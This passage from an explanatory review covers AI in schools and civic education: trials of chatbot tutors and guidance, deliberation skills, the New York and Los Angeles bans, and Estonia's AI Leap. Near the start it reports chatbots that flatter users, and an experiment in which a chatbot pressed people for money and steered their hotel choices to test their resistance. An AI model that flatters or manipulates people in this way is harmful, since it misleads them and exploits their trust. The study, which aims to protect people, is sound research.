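By contrast, warning people about a chatbot's flattery changed their opinion of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Warnings may help more when someone argues against you than when someone says you were right.

The warning halved persuasion, but that doesn't mean it improved judgement. People ought to change their minds when they hear a good argument, and the warning may have weakened the effect of good arguments along with bad ones. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should aim to make people more discerning, which means resisting manipulation while still learning from accurate information. The warning also came moments before the conversation, whereas a ninth-grade lesson would have to work years later without a reminder.

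Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson-like online game in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the reply that human raters would prefer, and they learn how a model can produce emotional appeals. Afterwards, 274 American adults met a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds of giving in were 42 percent lower among those who had played the game than among those who had watched a video on the history of AI. If 40 percent of people would otherwise give in, that reduction would lower the share to about 28 percent.

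The sample was small, the result barely reached statistical significance, and none of the three situations was political. The players were also less likely to donate to the charity, which is not clearly a benefit, although those who did donate gave more. Neither experiment included school-age children or measured whether the protection remained weeks later. Both fit the idea that people resist persuasion better when they understand how a system produces it, which schools could reasonably teach.

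### From the classroom to the polling station

None of the AI experiments described so far follows students from the classroom into civic life. Wang and colleagues come closest in that they counted what students did in a real classroom. They cite the research on open classrooms as a reason to expect wider benefits, including civic engagement. But their measurements end with the course, and the civic research they rely on is mostly correlational.

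Researchers could start cheaply by copying Sondheimer and Green and checking American voting records, which show who voted, though not for whom. The Tennessee middle school students whom Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned an AI tutor will all be old enough to vote by the early 2030s, and so will students in other trials. Researchers can look the students up if they keep the lists of group assignments and have permission to use them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in turnout from 50 to 55 percent, they would need about 1,600 students in each group, more than most of the trials so far have had in total.

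## What conditions favour the hopeful outcome?

Findings like those from Turkey, where plain GPT-4 harmed learning but a tutor that gave hints didn't, have led many people to a position between the hopeful and pessimistic cases. They think AI will strengthen or weaken students' abilities depending on how developers design it, how teachers have students use it, and who controls it.

The European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture concludes in *Friend or foe?* (2026) that students tend to learn more when they use generative AI to add to their own understanding, and less when they take its output at face value. It also thinks the 2025 PISA survey confirmed this, though a survey may not be enough to do so. Andreas Schleicher, who directs the OECD's work on education, wrote that students who use chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science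 than students who don't. He warned that AI may not be the cause, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on schools.

### Tools that strengthen and tools that replace

In 2016, David Krakauer, a complex systems researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, proposed a way to tell good mental tools from bad ones. A tool is complementary if people keep the ability after they lose the tool, as when someone trained on an abacus can do sums in her head without it. A tool is competitive if the ability gets worse once the tool is gone, as when a driver who always follows satellite navigation can't find her way across her own city without it.

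DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, has applied this test to deliberation. In these assemblies, randomly chosen people weigh evidence on a public question and recommend a decision. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, name seven skills that such discussions need and build. They call them muscles because people lose them without exercise. For each skill they list uses of AI that would probably replace it and uses that would probably strengthen it, such as these:

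| Skill | AI replaces it by | AI strengthens it by |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | guessing a person's position from her age, income and so on | asking her to set out her values and where they conflict |
| Reasoning | weighing the competing views for her | turning a dense briefing into a podcast or video |
| Dialogue | drafting what she says | translating live, so that people can answer one another |
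| Vulnerability (sharing feelings, tolerating conflict) | softening harsh language | pointing out a strong objection the group has passed over |
| Collaboration | summarising the discussion and presenting this as the group's view | drafting a summary for the group to revise |
| Imagination | telling the group what the future could look like | finding earlier attempts at a similar idea |
| Facilitation | deciding who speaks and for how long | giving a new facilitator private tips |

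Chwalisz and colleagues worked most of this out by reasoning, because few of these tools have been put through Krakauer's test. Some entries are open to dispute. For example, in the 2023 experiment on gun control, AI suggestions for politer wording made people's partners feel better understood. The tool may still fail Krakauer's test, because nobody checked whether the people who got the suggestions could word things more considerately without them.

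The web version, DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, adds that automated transcription takes no thinking away from anyone. An automated first summary does some of the group's work but may be worthwhile when time is short, while handing over the whole job of making sense of a discussion defeats the purpose of deliberating. The web version also acknowledges that a tool can weaken one skill and make another more accessible, as a calculator may do for mental arithmetic and higher mathematics.

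Krakauer's test is a little too lenient for schools. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey passes it, although students would have learned as much from a textbook. A school that pays for a tool should want it to leave students better off than the ordinary lesson would.

### What "it depends" leaves out

The claim that AI's effect on education "depends how you use it" is useful only if its supporters name conditions that ordinary schools could meet but could also fail to meet. Without such conditions, the same is true of almost everything, including television and textbooks, and a company that sells chatbots can agree with it as easily as a parent who wants them out of the classroom. Sarofian-Butin may well have made AI work for the 70 students in his own course, but few schools have a professor who will rebuild a course around it.

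The number of conditions matters too. If a good outcome needed seven conditions, and half of schools met each one independently of the others, fewer than one school in a hundred would meet all seven (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008). In practice, well-run schools would meet several together, and some conditions probably matter much more than others.

In *A principled way to think about AI in education*, Finkelstein (2025) suggests that teachers begin with the purpose of a lesson and decide which work students must do themselves, however well a machine could do it. People usually divide work according to what machines and humans each do well, but that division keeps moving. Computers used to be poor at reading images, for example, and are now very good at it. In civic education, the work students must do themselves surely includes reaching a judgement on a public question and defending it to someone who disagrees.

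### Trying the question first

Teachers could require students to attempt a question before they open the chatbot. The evidence that this helps is limited, because trials of hints and timing have had mixed results. The case is a little stronger for essays on open questions, where a student who has written her own argument can compare it with the chatbot's. Röttger's experiment also suggests that AI changes readers' impressions of a writer less when it starts from her own full paragraph. The rule is easy to introduce, but a teacher can enforce it only in class.

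### Guidance from a teacher

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested guidance for students in a required, graded econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. He built a chatbot for the course using ChatGPT and ten semesters of course notes, problem sets and exams. Before the midterm in 2025, a random third of the students got three messages introducing the chatbot and showing how it could help them prepare. Before the final exam, he again chose students at random, and about half got three emails on how to learn with the chatbot. The emails encouraged them to have it tutor them step by step, supplied prompts for practice questions and feedback, and told them to check its answers.

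The messages before the midterm raised the share of students who had used the chatbot from 51 to about 62 percent, but had almost no effect on their scores (0.05 standard deviations). The emails before the final exam raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 59th percentile. The pass rate rose from 65 to about 77 percent. Business students gained on the questions that asked them to reason in writing, while their multiple-choice scores hardly changed.

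Gallegos concludes that how students use AI matters more than whether they adopt it. His trials support this less firmly than the title suggests, because they involved different exams, and the final mattered more to students. The two effects differ by 0.17 standard deviations, and a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in four even if both sets of messages had worked equally well. The emails may also have led some students to study harder in general. The chatbot kept no record, so the only evidence of how students used it is what they reported themselves.

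About a third of the comparison group also reported seeing the advice, half of them through classmates, so the emails' full effect may be larger than 0.22. The intervention cost almost nothing, which makes guidance the easiest of the conditions to meet. But sending three emails to third-year university students is very different from having a teacher guide a class of 14-year-olds.

The think tank ThinkYoung found a similar pattern among younger students when it surveyed 5,000 people aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* reports that 36 percent of students without a teacher's guidance had AI do whole assignments for them, compared with 18 percent of those with guidance. Teachers who give guidance may also have keener classes, so guidance may not explain the whole difference. Among all the students, 79 percent had used AI for homework, but only 47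 percent had been shown how to use it.

### Back to a discussion with people

In *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It*, Menard describes a lesson about whether a town should cut a bus route to save money. The AI prompts a student who says the route costs too much to find the figure behind that claim, and a student who says the cut would strand people has to check which neighbourhoods the route serves. Then the teacher leads a discussion. Two students may agree on what the route costs but disagree about whether the savings justify the cut, and Menard thinks learning to tell these two questions apart prepares them for public meetings. He founded a company that works on AI for civic education, so he has a stake in such lessons.

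The best evidence for following private AI practice with real discussion is the trial at Columbia, where business students spoke up more in class after practising arguments with CAiSEY. The trial didn't compare students who went on to a discussion with students who only talked to the AI, so nobody knows how much of the benefit depends on the discussion. The case for discussion also rests partly on Mill's point that people need to hear opposing views from those who hold them.

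### Explaining it without the AI

Menard judges classroom AI by what a student can explain "once the screen is closed". The learning trials support this measure, and adopting it may also change how students use AI. The Turkish students' practice scores counted towards their grades, so they would have had less to gain from asking for answers if only unaided work had counted. This is a reasonable guess about motives, but no trial has changed the assessment while keeping everything else the same.

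The main obstacle is time. Ten minutes of conversation with each of 30 students takes five hours, and a secondary school teacher may have five such classes. A teacher could instead question three randomly chosen students from each class every week about their essays, so that each student is questioned about once every ten weeks without knowing when. Timed writing by hand takes even less of the teacher's time. With either method, the girl from Honduras might do worse than she deserves, because speaking and writing under pressure favour fluent students. She would need extra time or permission to answer in Spanish.

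### A tool that challenges the student

Users tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them, so a tool that challenges students has to be designed to do so. The Constructive Dialogue Institute's *The Difference Between Generic AI and AI Designed for Dialogue* (2026) names three dangers in using an ordinary chatbot to teach dialogue. The chatbot may do too much of the work, for example by supplying the most charitable reading of an opponent's view so that the student never has to find one. It may leave her confident without making her better at dialogue. And it may persuade her of a view instead of helping her understand it.

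The institute wants tools that withhold answers, give feedback after each round of practice, and judge students by standards that educators wrote. Its leading example is the Turkish mathematics trial, but the small Taiwanese trial of a Socratic chatbot gives some direct support. A tool that challenges students also has to stop at the right point. Menard points out that a prompt can keep requiring another source after the student has made a sound case.

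### Systems the public can inspect and choose

No experiment shows that students reason better when the public can inspect the AI they use. The case for inspection is that someone outside the company and the government must be able to notice a slanted answer and get it changed. Chwalisz and colleagues go further, calling for public investment in "civic AI", in which communities help decide how the systems work.

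Estonia has taken a modest step by publishing the risks of the national AI app it gives upper secondary students. The foundation in charge commissioned the analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* lists 12 risks, including that an app controlled by a foreign provider may convey values that conflict with Estonia's, that the provider may raise its price, and that students may turn away from human company. Parents in El Salvador have no comparable document about Grok. The Estonian analysis ran from January to June 2026, when students were already using the app.

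Being able to choose between apps is harder to secure than being able to inspect them. According to the same analysis, an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be lower in quality and less secure than a foreign one, so a small country can know the risks of a foreign app and still have no good alternative.

### Matching use to age

If students should learn a skill before they hand it over to AI, as most people on both sides agree, younger children should use AI less. The calculator studies partly support age limits, but there is little evidence about AI and young children.

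Age is also only a rough stand-in for skill. A 13-year-old may have mastered fractions and be a complete beginner at arguing about immigration. A school that follows the principle closely would let her use AI for fractions but have her work out arguments about immigration herself. This is more sensible than a rule based on age, but harder to explain to parents.

### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

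In September 2026 New York City, the largest school district in the United States, announced a one-year pause on student use of generative AI through eighth grade, when students are about 13 or 14. The pause covers nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the district's students. High school students may make limited use of AI for subjects such as "AI literacy" and "career readiness" (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). The policy exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities and for those learning English.

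Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that the ban covers AI tutors as well as chatbots. Teachers may still use approved tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans. Parents had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms, so in one respect New York met the condition of public choice better than most places.

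Los Angeles went further with a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) describes New York's decision as part of a growing national movement to limit AI and screens in schools.

The bans are easier to defend than many technologists think. There is little evidence that AI in class helps children under 14, and waiting a year would do them little harm even if the tools turn out to be good. But schools control only the school day, and RAND found that nearly half of American middle school students already use AI for homework. A teacher who can't open a chatbot in class can't easily show those students how to question its answers, and they would not get that lesson until ninth grade.

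It will also be hard to learn much from New York's experiment, because the city introduced limits on laptops and tablets at the same time: none in class through second grade, 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 in middle school. If test scores rise next year, nobody will be able to tell which rule caused the increase.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's AI Leap programme comes closest to trying several of the conditions together. The country judged that a ban wouldn't work, because most of its students were already using commercial chatbots. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes how Estonia prepared teachers first. From August 2025 teachers got free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini, and they met in groups to work out uses for their own subjects. Students in grades 10 and 11 got a separate app in late January 2026, after parliament changed the law to allow it.

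OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the app on ChatGPT. A student who asks it for an essay on Greek gods gets questions back, such as what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Its developers check it against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, including whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

Visak (2026), who runs the programme, reports that 154 of 156 upper secondary schools joined. By March, though, only 7,700 of about 20,000 eligible students had activated an account, and just under half of those used it each week, which is fewer than one eligible student in five. The 182 students who rated the app gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5, and when asked whether they would recommend it, critics outnumbered fans by 27.5 percentage points. That is a small group, and the roughly 900 students who had tested the app earlier liked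 being asked questions. Still, students can easily turn to ChatGPT instead. Seven mathematics teachers interviewed for Jaana Kivi's master's thesis said students often used AI to get solutions quickly.

Schools have also differed a great deal. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers in five schools. In some schools, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password. Teachers have also found it easier to change homework than assessment. In Visak's spring 2026 survey of 880 teachers, 71 percent had changed their homework because of AI, but only 31 percent had changed how they assess students.

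Nobody yet knows whether the programme helps Estonian students learn more. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, using chat logs and standardised tests, with results due by the end of 2026. One weakness of the trial is that OpenAI helped to build the product being tested. Estonia is expanding the programme across general and vocational schools before the results are in, according to a November announcement by Eurydice, the EU's information network on education. Visak told Õpetajate Leht (*Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026) that children in the lower grades also use AI on a massive scale, though the app isn't yet for them.

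Other countries may struggle to copy Estonia's use of AI in schools, as Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu says in the Education Technology Society podcast episode *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?* Estonia has about 150 upper secondary schools and put computers in all its schools in the 1990s. The United States has some 13,000 school districts, each of which would have to choose a tool, train its teachers and check the results.

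### UNESCO's advice and schools without a policy

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, can recommend policies but can't impose them. Its 2023 guidance on generative AI called for a minimum age of 13 for classroom use and for teacher training. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025) is less definite, collecting 21 essays with conflicting views. In one, the linguist Emily Bender argues that schools don't have to accept AI as inevitable. In the foreword, Stefania Giannini, who leads UNESCO's work on education, calls education a "battleground" for commercial AI models and asks for public dialogue about what schools should do. That is good advice for ministries with time to consult people, but it doesn't help teachers who have to set essays now.

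Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026) reports a poll of 545 schoolteachers for the American broadcaster NPR, with a margin of error of five points. Only 33 percent said their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 23 percent said it had one on teachers' use. 52 percent said their school had offered no guidance or that they weren't sure what the guidance was. Yet 78 percent thought schools should teach responsible use of AI.

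Teachers have been making their own rules in the meantime. In the same poll, 39 percent required more work by hand, and 39 percent required more work in class, so many American students already face some assessment without AI. But a student with six teachers may have six sets of rules, and she can't learn from them how to tell whether AI is helping her think or thinking for her.

### Will companies supply such tools?

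Several of the conditions require companies to make a product that is less pleasant to use. A chatbot that refuses to write the essay will lose users to one that writes it. Companies that earn money from subscriptions or attention have little reason to accept that loss, even if their staff care about education.

When a ministry or a school pays, the buyer wants students to learn and can insist on features that students dislike. Estonia required that the company not train its models on students' conversations and that the app be able to direct a troubled student to local support services. The first year cost €4 million, or about €200 per student, including the work with teachers. The state and private partners split the cost equally. At the same price per student, a programme for New York's roughly 300,000 older students would cost about €60 million a year, which a large district could fund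 if it chose to.

OpenAI has its own reasons to meet such demands. In January 2026 it launched Education for Countries, a programme that helps governments bring AI into schools, and Fintech Baltic describes the Estonian deal as part of that effort. In OpenAI's announcement of the deal, its head of education said it would help make Estonia's future workforce "AI-ready". A company may accept low profits on a school app if students go on to buy its other products as adults.

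OpenAI's report on schools, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, concedes that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It advises governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse, a requirement that would have to apply to OpenAI as well.

No buyer sets requirements for the free chatbot that a student opens at home, but what the student wants from it can change. If her grade depends on what she can explain without help, she has a reason to choose a chatbot that questions her, and companies have a reason to offer one.
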